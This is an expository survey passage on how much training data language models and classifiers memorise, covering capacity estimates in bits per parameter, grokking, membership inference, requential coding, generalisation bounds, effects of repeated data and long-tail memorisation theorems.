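Estimates of bits stored per parameter also depend on which parameters are counted. Basareh and colleagues' largest dataset contained 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that could recall them had 4,617 parameters in its layers and roughly 316,000 in the table that assigns a vector to each entity and relation. Counting all of these gives 2.2 bits per parameter, but leaving out the table would raise the figure to about 150, far more than a 32-bit number can hold.

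Basareh and colleagues' main finding is that the model's width, the length of those vectors, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They therefore describe capacity as growing exponentially with width. But the table needs one vector for every entity, so the total number of parameters still grew roughly in line with the information stored.

Parameters of the same kind can store different amounts depending on where they are in the model. Tan and colleagues placed adapters with about 37,000 parameters in different parts of their small model. An adapter in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter. One in the attention layers, which pass information between positions, stored 2.03. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a good summary for one family of models after long training on random tokens, but there is no reason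 to treat it as a constant of neural networks.

### When text outgrows the model

Random tokens contain no patterns to generalise from, so they cannot be used to study how memorisation interacts with generalisation. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on short passages of deduplicated web text, using a larger model as the reference.

As the number of passages grew, unintended memorisation first rose, much as it had with random tokens. It fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity, so the model stored less in total about a larger training set.

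In double descent, test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again as a model or data set grows. In these experiments, it appeared at about the point where the information in the training data began to exceed the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer store its examples separately, it has to share information between them, which leads it to generalise.

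In a large enough training set, a model saves more bits by storing a regularity that many passages share than by using the same space to store particular passages. Suppose that a regularity of English takes a million bits to store and saves ten bits on every passage. With 20,000 passages, the regularity saves 200,000 bits, while storing particular passages in the same space would save a million. With a million passages, the regularity saves ten million bits, and stored passages still save only one million. A model without room for both then gets a lower training loss by storing the regularity.

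Morris and colleagues also tested extraction by giving models the beginning of a passage and checking whether they continued it word for word. With a large enough training set, the success rate on training passages fell to the rate on unseen passages. That rate was above zero because some continuations are predictable to anyone who knows the language. At that size, a correct continuation of an average passage that occurs only once was no longer evidence of memorisation.

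### Does memorisation come first?

The 2025 version of the paper describes generalisation as beginning once capacity is full, and calls this "grokking". The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, still gives the figure of 3.6 bits but no longer uses the word. Grokking normally happens within a single training run. Morris and colleagues compared different models trained on different amounts of data, and a change seen between those models need not happen in the same order within one run.

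Some experiments that track individual training runs contradict the idea that a model fills its capacity before it generalises. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, small transformers learned division modulo a prime from half of all possible equations. Many of them generalised without delay, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to store all the training labels. If spare capacity were enough to make a model memorise first, these models would have shown grokking, in which generalisation comes only after a delay.

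Comparing two learning times to see which was shorter gave a better prediction of grokking. The first was the number of epochs a model needed to generalise on the division task, and the second was the number it needed to fit the same quantity of random labels. The second time grew exponentially with the fraction of capacity that the labels would occupy. By the fitted formula, labels that occupy a tenth of the capacity need about 37 epochs, and labels that occupy half need about 3,100.

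A larger model has more spare capacity, so it memorises the same data faster. It also generalises sooner, but this time falls less steeply with size. Below a certain size, a model therefore takes less time to generalise than to memorise, and generalisation is not delayed. Larger models memorise first and generalise later, which is called grokking. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking became consistent, although grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted.

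The formulas also implied that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was only roughly right, since some models did so at 173, 181 and 191, though none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199. The evidence comes from one kind of arithmetic in very small networks, and the predictions need recalibrating whenever the training settings change.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute the order in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They trained three transformers on six-token strings from an artificial grammar with known entropy and a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Encoding a string takes 35.44 bits if every token is treated as equally likely, and an average of 20.93 bits using the grammar's true probabilities. An average below 20.93 bits on the training strings therefore indicates memorisation.

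In all three models, the code lengths of training strings and new strings at first fell together towards 20.93 bits. In the smallest model, both stayed near that value for a million steps. In the middle one, the code lengths of training strings later fell below it, while those of new strings rose. The same gap was much larger in the largest model, which eventually gave almost every training string a higher probability than almost every new one.

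The experiment shows that a model can generalise before it reaches its storage capacity. However, the experiment's design strongly favours generalisation at the start. The grammar allows two million strings, and one million of them were in the training set. Learning the grammar saves 14.5 bits per string. Memorising the whole training set perfectly would save only one more bit per string, bringing the average down to log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.93 bits.

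Capacity still seems to explain which of the models memorised. Wang and colleagues built the training set from 50,000 of the 100,000 possible five-token cores, and recording which ones they chose takes about 100,000 bits. Going by their dimensions, the three models had roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter they could hold about 7,000, 110,000 and 720,000 bits. The first had far too little room, the second just about enough and the third plenty, which matches the pattern of memorisation. Capacity thus limits how much a model can eventually memorise but doesn't determine what it learns first.

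Natural text contains both broad regularities and unpredictable details, so memorisation and generalisation may overlap. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) argues that the two emerged in parallel at around step 5,000 of training.

### Recognising the training examples

If a model can store only a few bits about each training example, it should be hard to tell which examples it trained on. Attempts to tell are called membership inference attacks. The simplest kind classifies a passage as training data if the model's loss on it is low.

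Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts how well this attack works from a model's capacity and the size of its training set. They then tested the curve's predictions on larger models. The table gives the results for one with 1.5 billion parameters. The F1 score combines the share of flagged passages that were in the training set with the share of training passages that the attack flagged. A score of about 0.5 here means that the attack is useless.

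| Training passages | Capacity per passage, at 3.6 bits per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 million | about 30 bits | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 77 million | about 70 bits | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 19 million | nearly 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.959 |

The predictions were close, and the largest error was in the middle of the range, where the curve is steepest. This is evidence that the relationship holds for models much larger than those in which Morris and colleagues measured capacity, which had at most 20 million parameters. It doesn't directly confirm the figure of 3.6 bits, because a curve fitted to attack scores could fit well even if that constant were wrong. The curve also predicts that the attack will fail on an average passage from the training data of today's large language models, because they train on far more text per parameter.

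That prediction covers only simple attacks based on loss. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests a stronger attack, which trains 128 further models on random halves of a pool of text and uses them to estimate the expected loss on a particular passage with and without training on it. This corrects for passages that are easy for any model to predict.

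Hayes and colleagues attacked models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured success by the probability that a training passage gets a higher score than a new one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The attack beat guessing on all of these models but never reached 0.7. It achieved 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. Repeating data helped the attack, whose success on a model with 44 million parameters rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it.

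The attack can succeed even if the model's capacity is small. At 3.6 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, a model can store at most 0.18 bits per token on average. The passages were about 400 tokens long, so this allows about 72 bits per passage, enough for a well-calibrated attack to detect. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well the attack worked on an example and whether they could extract it, so a model may store enough about a text to reveal that it was in the training data, but far too little to reproduce it.

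### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a recent language model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits. By the storage inequality, memorisation can lower its average training loss by at most

28.8 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

below the entropy of the source. Almost everything such a model gains over a uniform guess must therefore come from regularities of the source.

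The capacity figure is an extrapolation, because this model has 400 times as many parameters as the largest in the random-token experiment. Those small models were also trained on the same sequences many times, while a large model may train on most of its text only once. It is hard to predict how this difference affects storage. Few repetitions lowered the estimates in the experiments with invented biographies, but Nguyen and colleagues found that models get better at memorising with practice. After training on one set of random strings, their models memorised a second set faster, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new strings after one exposure.

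The training method also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition through supervised training, in which it learned to predict given answers, and through reinforcement learning, in which it received rewards for correct answers it generated. At equal accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did. When the researchers planted two-digit secrets in the answers, supervised training stored 92% of the secrets' bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance and so received no reward for it.

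The conclusion for the 8-billion-parameter model does not depend much on the exact capacity. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the greatest possible drop is about 0.0004 bits per token. Even if all 32 bits of each full-precision parameter stored training data, the drop could be at most 0.017 bits per token. This second limit does not rely on extrapolation from small models.

A model that stores a repeated passage once can save bits on every copy, so the saving would exceed the limit if we counted each copy as new information. The entropy in the inequality must therefore be the entropy of the whole training set, to which a second copy adds almost nothing.

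The limit is also an average over all tokens, and a model can divide its capacity among them very unevenly. If text still needs three bits per token after the model has used every regularity, 28.8 billion bits are enough to store 9.6 billion tokens word for word. That is less than 0.1% of the training set, but it is as much text as tens of thousands of books.

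## Can a language model generalise by compression all the same?

The bounds that explain how classifiers generalise require a short description of the trained model, but they don't require compressible training data. A language model trained on high-entropy text could therefore satisfy them if what it has learned can be described in few bits per training token. However, applying a bound requires an actual code for the model, and the obvious code for a language model is far too long.

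### The data inside the prequential code

The prequential code worked well for image labels because the receiver, who trains a model on each batch as it arrives, already had the images. With a language model, the receiver starts with none of the text, so the message has to encode all of it.

Let P be the source, Xₜ the batch at step t, and Mₜ the model just before it trains on that batch. *Requential Coding* splits the expected length of the code into two sums:

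Σ H(Xₜ) + Σ KL(P‖Mₜ).

The length of a language model's prequential code is the entropy of the data plus the model's approximation error, the extra bits needed because its probabilities are not yet right. As the model improves, the total error grows more slowly, but the total entropy keeps growing at the same rate even if the model has stopped learning. On a thousand random 64-bit strings, for example, a model that starts by giving every bit a probability of 1/2 cannot improve. Its prequential code still takes 64,000 bits, although a one-line program could describe the same model.

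In the paper that introduced requential coding, transformers with 100 million parameters were each trained on two billion tokens. The prequential code for these models was longer than their parameters stored at 32 bits each.

One remedy is to subtract the bits that the same data take under the final model, as in the prequential regret of a classifier. This leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, used it to estimate how much information a language model accumulates. After D tokens, the loss of a model with N parameters roughly follows E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The first two terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves about

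[β/(1 − β)] × B × D^(1−β).

With a fitted β of 0.37, ten times as much text adds only about four times as much information.

This estimate cannot be used in a bound, because nobody can rebuild the model from a difference between two code lengths. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that each length is only an upper limit on the shortest possible code length, so the difference may be smaller than the model's true description length.

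### Sending a sample without choosing which

Requential coding avoids sending the training text. A model trained on a different random sample from the same source would have been about as good, so the receiver can use any sample with the right statistics, and such a sample takes far fewer bits to send than the original.

Alice and Bob start with the same random number generator and identical copies of an untrained network, called the student. Alice also has a teacher, usually a network of the same design that she trains on real text. At each step, the student's current probabilities and the shared random numbers define the same numbered list of candidate batches for both of them. Alice picks one candidate by a rule that makes her choice equivalent to a random draw from the teacher, and sends Bob its number. Bob generates that batch, and both train their copies of the student on it. At the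 end, Bob has an exact copy of Alice's trained student, although he has never had the teacher or any real text.

Suppose that a batch is a single letter. The student gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives A 3/4 and B 1/4. Alice goes down the list, accepting any A she comes to but accepting a B only one time in three. The letter she ends up with is then an A three times out of four, as it would be if the teacher had produced it. Sending one particular letter drawn from the teacher would take 0.81 bits on average, the entropy of the teacher's distribution. The number of an accepted candidate can take much less. With a more efficient selection rule than this one, and apart from a small overhead, its cost is the divergence of the student from the teacher:

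KL(teacher‖student) = 3/4 × log₂ 1.5 + 1/4 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.19 bits.

If the two networks agreed completely, Alice could always take the first candidate, and the message would need almost no bits, however unpredictable the letters were. The overhead is a few bits per message, which is negligible for batches of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Alice would take far too long to find her candidates, because the number she has to examine grows exponentially with the divergence. For a batch that takes 1,000 bits to encode, she would have to examine about 2^1000 candidates. The developers therefore calculate the length of the code without producing it, which is enough for a generalisation bound because the bound requires only that the code exists. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of an ordinary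 training run.

The code is shortest when the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student. The developers average the teacher's recent weights so that the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. At intervals they also reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrain it on real text until its loss returns to its previous level. They don't train the student during this time, so the retraining adds no bits to the code.

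### About one bit per parameter

*Requential Coding* reports code lengths per token roughly 10 to 100 times shorter than those of the prequential code on web text and images. For compute-optimal language models, the total code length was about one bit per parameter. A model is compute-optimal when its developer divides a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text to minimise loss, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Describing such a model therefore takes about 0.05 bits per training token.

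In a series of networks ranging from 14 million to one billion parameters, larger models had shorter descriptions at the same loss. A larger network learns more from each token, so it needs fewer corrections from the teacher. Groups of up to eight networks with averaged predictions showed the same effect. Part of the advantage may come from the extra computation Bob does when he runs a larger network, and the developers think smaller models could be compressed further with the same computing power.

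The code also limits memorisation. The student gets information about the real text only through Alice's messages, so its sample-specific information cannot exceed their total length. At one bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, this limit averages 0.05 bits per token.

The main limitation is that all of this describes the student. The teacher is the model trained on real text, the kind developers normally release, and the code does not reproduce it. The student's loss on real text stays close to the teacher's, so some model with almost the same predictive ability has a short description. But two models with similar average losses can have memorised very different things. If the teacher has stored a phone number from a single document, the student can learn it only if the number appears in a batch drawn from the teacher.

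The code may also be longer than necessary. Its length can only grow, so it includes information that the student learned early in training and later lost.

### How much there is to learn

Because the code leaves out the entropy of the data, its length indicates how much structure the model found in them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues call the underlying quantity epiplexity. Let X be a data set and T a limit on computing time. Consider all the programs that can assign a probability to the data within that time, and take the one that minimises

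length of the program + expected code length of X under the program.

The first part is the epiplexity of the data, and the second is their time-bounded entropy. For the thousand random strings, the best program is very short and gives every bit a probability of 1/2, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is 64,000 bits. For strings of alternating zeros and ones, both quantities are small. A conditional version for classification counts only the program that predicts the label from the image, not what would be needed to generate the image.

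The time limit matters because a short rule can produce data that look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the string has no more entropy than the seed. An observer with realistic computing power can't do this, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues prove that for such an observer the string has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

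They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of three cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. The loss soon reached its minimum under the first rule and never fell under the second. Under the third, it kept falling slowly throughout training, and only this rule produced data with high epiplexity.

Of the real data tested, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small photographs. The photographs contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was estimated to be random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. High-entropy data can therefore contain little that a model can learn. *Requential Coding* similarly ranks text above images, and both far above random or endlessly repeating strings.

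These rankings depend on how the data are presented. When Finzi, Qiu and colleagues estimated epiplexity from published loss curves, it was much higher for images represented by a learned code than for raw pixels. Chess games also had higher epiplexity, and higher loss, when the final position came before the moves instead of after them. After further training, the models that had seen the position first were better at evaluating positions but no better at solving puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, and a high value does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for another task.

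### A guarantee for each token

The bounds for classifiers assume independent examples and a loss with an upper limit. But tokens in a document depend on one another, and a language model's loss on a token has no upper limit, because the model can give that token an arbitrarily small probability.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first generalisation bounds for large language models that ruled anything out. It treated each document as one example and capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. But language models have far more parameters than training documents, so the compressed description of the model had to be extremely short. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues note that the necessary compression, by a factor of more than 100, "cripples model performance".

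Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points. They bounded the model's expected loss when each training token is drawn afresh given the same context. The differences between actual and expected losses tend to cancel out over a long text, even though the tokens depend on one another. Because there are far more tokens than documents, milder compression was enough, and they obtained useful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

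Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened this bound in 2025. Let L be the model's description length in bits, D the number of training tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. Apart from a negligible term for the chance of failure, the model's complexity per token is C = L ln 2 / D. With high probability,

loss on redrawn tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C).

The losses are in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the last term is what capping the loss adds to the bound. The earlier bound had √C instead of C in its largest term, which made that term bigger because C is well below 1. If the description comes from rounding the parameters, the bound must also include the resulting increase in loss.

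Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues take as typical a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. If the training loss is two nats, the bound guarantees a loss below 3.8, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. They also evaluated the bound for Pythia, a family of open language models, with parameters rounded to four bits. The bound improved with model size, but its two largest terms did not shrink, because bits and tokens per parameter were fixed.

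Requential coding reduces those terms. With one bit per parameter and no loss from rounding, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.66 nats, or 0.95 bits. For a student with 247 million parameters that predicts web text one character at a time, *Requential Coding* reports a gap of at most 0.26 nats, or 0.38 bits, per character. For compute-optimal models, the new bound was tighter than the bound for a hypothetical method that stores each parameter in four bits without losing accuracy. The number of bits per parameter fell steadily as models grew. If that trend continues, the bound on the gap will approach zero.

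However, these bounds cover new continuations of the training contexts, which is a weaker guarantee than covering new documents. Suppose someone adds to a good language model a table of 15-bit fingerprints, one for the opening of each training document, and makes the model predict nonsense after any opening that isn't in the table. With 1,000 tokens per document, the table adds only 0.015 bits per token to the description. In the one-bit example, this raises the bound by about 0.15 nats, yet the model fails on almost every new document. Training is unlikely to produce such a model, but the bound does not rule it out. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the step from single tokens to whole sequences is not fully understood.

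As with classifiers, developers have little need for these bounds to check that a model generalises. When a model trains in a single pass through the text, it predicts each batch before training on it, so the losses on its loss curve are already test losses. The bounds also don't fully explain why a model generalises. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues say that the loss curve shows that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

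### When the text repeats

When a model trains for several epochs, the loss on each batch is a test loss only during the first pass. *Requential Coding* applied the bound to a model that trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was lowest after about one epoch, because the training loss kept falling but the complexity terms rose faster than the loss fell. Experiments suggest that overfitting on repeated text usually becomes harmful much later than this.

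*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text by how much fresh text would have given the same loss. In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones only after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. The bound therefore predicts the direction of the change but not its timing. This is unsurprising, because an upper bound on test loss need not be lowest where the test loss itself is lowest.

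Repeating the training text too many times can make a model worse. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single epoch on the same text, and about a quarter of those ended with a higher test loss than the single epoch. An influential 2023 scaling law by Muennighoff and colleagues cannot represent this, because it treats repeated tokens as fresh tokens of reduced value, so more epochs can only help. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) likewise found that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model eventually rose with more passes through the same 200 million tokens. On that text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the number of epochs and the learning rate were tuned.

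Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition, compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, depends mainly on

z = (R − 1) × N/U,

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The extra loss was roughly proportional to z. The ratio N/U also determines how much capacity the model has for each distinct token, so the formula fits the idea that overfitting comes from storage. It requires both room to store the text and enough repetition to do so. On a fixed body of text, test loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about four for one with two billion, which has roughly 16 times the capacity per token. Text with lower entropy also suffered sooner from repetition, as one would expect if it takes fewer bits to store.

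Spare capacity makes overfitting possible, but the training method also affects how much occurs. Replaying one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that a strong penalty on large weights reduces overfitting by about 70%.

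### Do the layers compress their input?

The information bottleneck makes a claim about what the layers do with a particular text, which a short description does not directly show. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim on full-sized language models, taking the input X to be the text up to the current token and the target Y to be the text after it. The theory then predicts that a layer's representation Z first gains information about Y and later loses information about X.

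Their estimator scales each token's vector to the same length, so only its direction matters. It compares the vector with 100 random directions and divides the vector's weight among them, giving more to closer ones. Averaging over all tokens gives a distribution over the 100 directions, whose entropy measures how widely the vectors are spread. The researchers repeat the calculation for vectors that share an input, such as all occurrences of one word. The average drop in entropy is their estimate of I(X;Z), and they estimate I(Y;Z) in the same way. They call the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) "optimality".

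OLMo2 is a family of open models whose developers released versions saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the information about the following token rose first. As the loss began to level off, the information about the current token fell, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the information about the following token also rose at first, but the ratio then wavered and drifted slowly away from 1.

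Across 47 finished models, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the current token correlated at −0.38, and information about the next token had no significant relationship with performance. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was how far a model's representations separated answers that people prefer from answers they reject, which has little to do with compression.

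The short contexts are the most serious weakness. A language model's input is all of the preceding text, but most longer sequences occur too rarely to support an estimate. Conklin and colleagues therefore used at most four tokens, and most of their results use only one. By that measure, a layer compresses its input when it replaces the identity of the current word with information about the rest of the sentence, even if it then has more information about the text as a whole. Their results suggest that something like this happens, since in the better models a smaller share of the information concerned the current token and a larger share concerned the few tokens before it.

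The limit used to judge the models is also a simplification. Nobody can compute the true bottleneck curve for natural language, so the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) is used instead. The true curve can lie below this line, so even the best possible representation could have a ratio below 1. A low ratio therefore does not prove that a model keeps useless information.

With short contexts, the line is not even a firm limit. Suppose the first two tokens of a text are independent coin tosses and the third copies the first. At the second token, a layer that keeps only the first has one bit of information about the next token and none about the current one, which puts it above the line. The line is a firm limit only if all of the layer's information about the target comes through X, and here it comes from the first token, which X excludes. Conklin and colleagues found a few four-token estimates above the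 line, which they attribute to noise in sparse data.

Finally, the estimator is a smoother version of sorting outputs into bins, so Goldfeld and colleagues' explanation of the early bottleneck plots may apply here too. The curves may show how tightly the representations cluster rather than how much information they have lost. Conklin and colleagues present their estimates as comparisons on a fixed sample of text, not as the true entropy of the representations. Their results are good evidence that representations reorganise in a similar way across many large models, but much weaker evidence that the layers discard information about the full input or that discarding it causes generalisation.

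### What a language model discards

Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* compares a language model to a JPEG file, which discards details of a photograph that people hardly notice. The model's parameters can't hold everything, and training to predict the next token determines which information they keep.

The comparison fits the parameters, which are a lossy compression of the training text because they cannot reproduce most of it. But a language model's loss, unlike an image classifier's, still counts the details that the parameters leave out. Lossless compression, which would let a receiver recover the text exactly, requires both the model and a message as long as the total loss.

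If text has an entropy of three bits per token, training on 20 tokens per parameter means 60 bits of text for each parameter. The student in requential coding can contain at most one sixtieth of that, and even a network filled to its measured capacity could hold only 6%. Training can therefore leave most of the unpredictable detail out of the model, even though every token contributes to the loss. With one parameter per token, a network could hold the entire text.

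## When does accurate prediction itself require storing training examples?

Accurate prediction on new data can require a model to memorise training examples, because the model has to learn the source of the data from a limited sample. If the sample contains only one example of some kind, that example is the learner's only information about that kind. The model may then have to memorise the example's label, and in some problems almost all of its content. A model that already matched the source perfectly would not need to store any examples.

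### The long tail

Feldman wanted to explain why classifiers typically fit 95% to 100% of their training labels even when they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Such classifiers fit many labels they could not have predicted, and the benefit of fitting them is not obvious.

His explanation starts by treating a class such as "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations, for example different species seen from different angles. Their frequencies usually have a long tail, so many rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the data. A sample therefore contains many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation.

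Suppose that half of the data come from 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from a million subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 2 million. In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 184 subpopulations from the first group and 500 from the second will appear exactly once. Those 184 account for 18.4% of new examples, while the 500 account for only 0.025%. But the learner can't tell from a single example which group it came from. To be accurate on the 184, it must therefore fit all 684 labels, even though the other 500 barely improve its accuracy.

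Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not fitting them:

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model mislabels.

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.00027, so each unfitted singleton adds 0.027 percentage points to the error. Feldman also calculated this added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that can only guess the labels of its singletons has an error about seven percentage points higher.

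The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is to fit it, even though some labels fitted this way will be wrong. When a subpopulation has many examples, a learner can detect a wrong label by comparing it with the others, and fitting it can reduce accuracy.

Experiments support this account. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from the training set significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image made the model much worse on the paired test image but had no significant effect on other test images. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that some training methods make it harder for a network to fit random labels without reducing its accuracy on real ones, which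 seems to show that memorisation is unnecessary. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly but reached a test accuracy of at most 78%, so they must have memorised many of those labels.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

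### When the label is not enough

A label takes only a few bits, so Feldman's argument does not require a model to store whole examples. Brown and colleagues constructed two problems in which an accurate model must store them. In the simplest version of each, there are as many equally common subpopulations as training examples, and about 37% of the examples are singletons.

The first problem is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of d random bits. A training example is a prefix of this string, of random length, with a few bits flipped, and its label is the next bit. The model later sees another prefix of the same string and must predict the bit that follows. The new prefix can end at any position, so a model that has seen only one example of the string needs to store every bit of that example.

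Some of those bits are wrong, but the learner cannot identify which ones. If d is 1,000 and one bit in ten is wrong, specifying the mistakes in a singleton takes about 235 bits on average. These bits are sample-specific information, because even someone who knew the reference string could not predict them. Brown and colleagues proved that a learner must store almost all the sample-specific information in its singletons as its accuracy approaches the best possible.

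The second problem is a simplified form of image classification. Each input has d binary features, and its label is the cluster it belongs to. Each cluster fixes the values of a few features, and coin tosses determine the rest.

In a cluster of inputs with eight binary features, the second might be fixed at 1, the fifth at 0 and the seventh at 1, with the other five random. The training set contains one example from the cluster, 01100110. The three fixed features are enough to recognise other members, but the learner doesn't know which three they are, because the example fits all 56 possible choices equally well. It can only compare new inputs with the whole string. A new member of the cluster matches the string in 5.5 positions on average, while an unrelated input matches in four. If the learner stored only the first four features, the averages would be 2.5 and two, which are much harder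 to tell apart. Storing the whole string means storing five random bits that are specific to the example and irrelevant to its label.

If the second example is 11100011, the first, sixth and eighth features have changed, so they cannot be fixed and the learner can forget them.

For both problems, Brown and colleagues proved that any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must satisfy

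I(X;M|P) ≥ c × n × d

for some constant c above zero. The training set contains at most about nd bits, so the model has to store a constant fraction of everything it was given. This holds for every training method and every kind of model. For the cluster problem, their proof cannot show that a model must store more than about 72% of the bits in its singletons, but they conjecture that the true figure is close to 100%.

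The cluster problem is a classification problem, so the contrast between classifiers and generative models is not absolute. With 500 clusters, a label takes about nine bits. Given the clusters, the features almost determine the label, so even a training loss close to zero would require almost no storage. The classifier needs to store the inputs only to be accurate on new data. It can discard irrelevant details only if the training set has enough examples to distinguish them from relevant ones.

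The earlier bound on test error cannot explain accurate prediction in the cluster problem when d is large. The bound is useful only if the model's description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example, and an accurate learner for this problem needs a number of bits per example proportional to d.

### Recovering the stored examples

Brown and colleagues tested whether an attacker could extract the stored information. They trained two ordinary classifiers on 500 examples with 1,000 features each, drawn from 500 clusters. The attacker could query the trained model, knew the label of a singleton, and tried to reconstruct that singleton's features. Random guessing would get half of the features right.

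Using the better of two simple attacks on each model, the attacker recovered practically every feature from a logistic regression classifier and 97.7% of features from a small neural network. Neither model was designed to store examples. Both classified new examples accurately when the cluster had appeared in the training set, with errors of 1.3% and 3.4%.

After about 750 updates in one training run, the network still misclassified almost every new example from the singleton clusters, but the attack recovered almost 90% of the singletons' features. The network had stored the singletons well before it could use them to classify new examples.

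### How much one more example saves

The storage requirement in Brown's theorem comes from singletons, which are clusters with only one training example. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu asked how much a model must store when it has several examples of a cluster. They studied the simpler task of telling members of one cluster from random inputs.

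Suppose there are 10,000 features, and the cluster fixes each one with a probability of 4%, or about 400 of them. A new member matches a stored example in 5,200 features on average and a random input matches it in 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. A classifier with a threshold of 5,100 matches is wrong about 2% of the time. If it stores fewer features, the gap between the averages shrinks faster than the random variation, so it makes more errors. It needs about 4,100 stored features for an error rate of 10%.

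Each further example rules out features that vary, so at first the share of fixed features among those that remain almost doubles with each example. The number of features to store is inversely proportional to the square of this share.

| Examples of the cluster | Features that have not varied | Share of these that are fixed | Features to store for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4% | 4,100 |
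| 2 | 5,200 | 8% | 1,100 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 14% | 320 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 25% | 105 |

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu used strong data processing inequalities to rule out large savings by any method, including those that store something other than a selection of features. These inequalities apply when the training data and a new example are weakly connected, and they limit the model's information about the new example to at most a small fraction r of its information about the training data.

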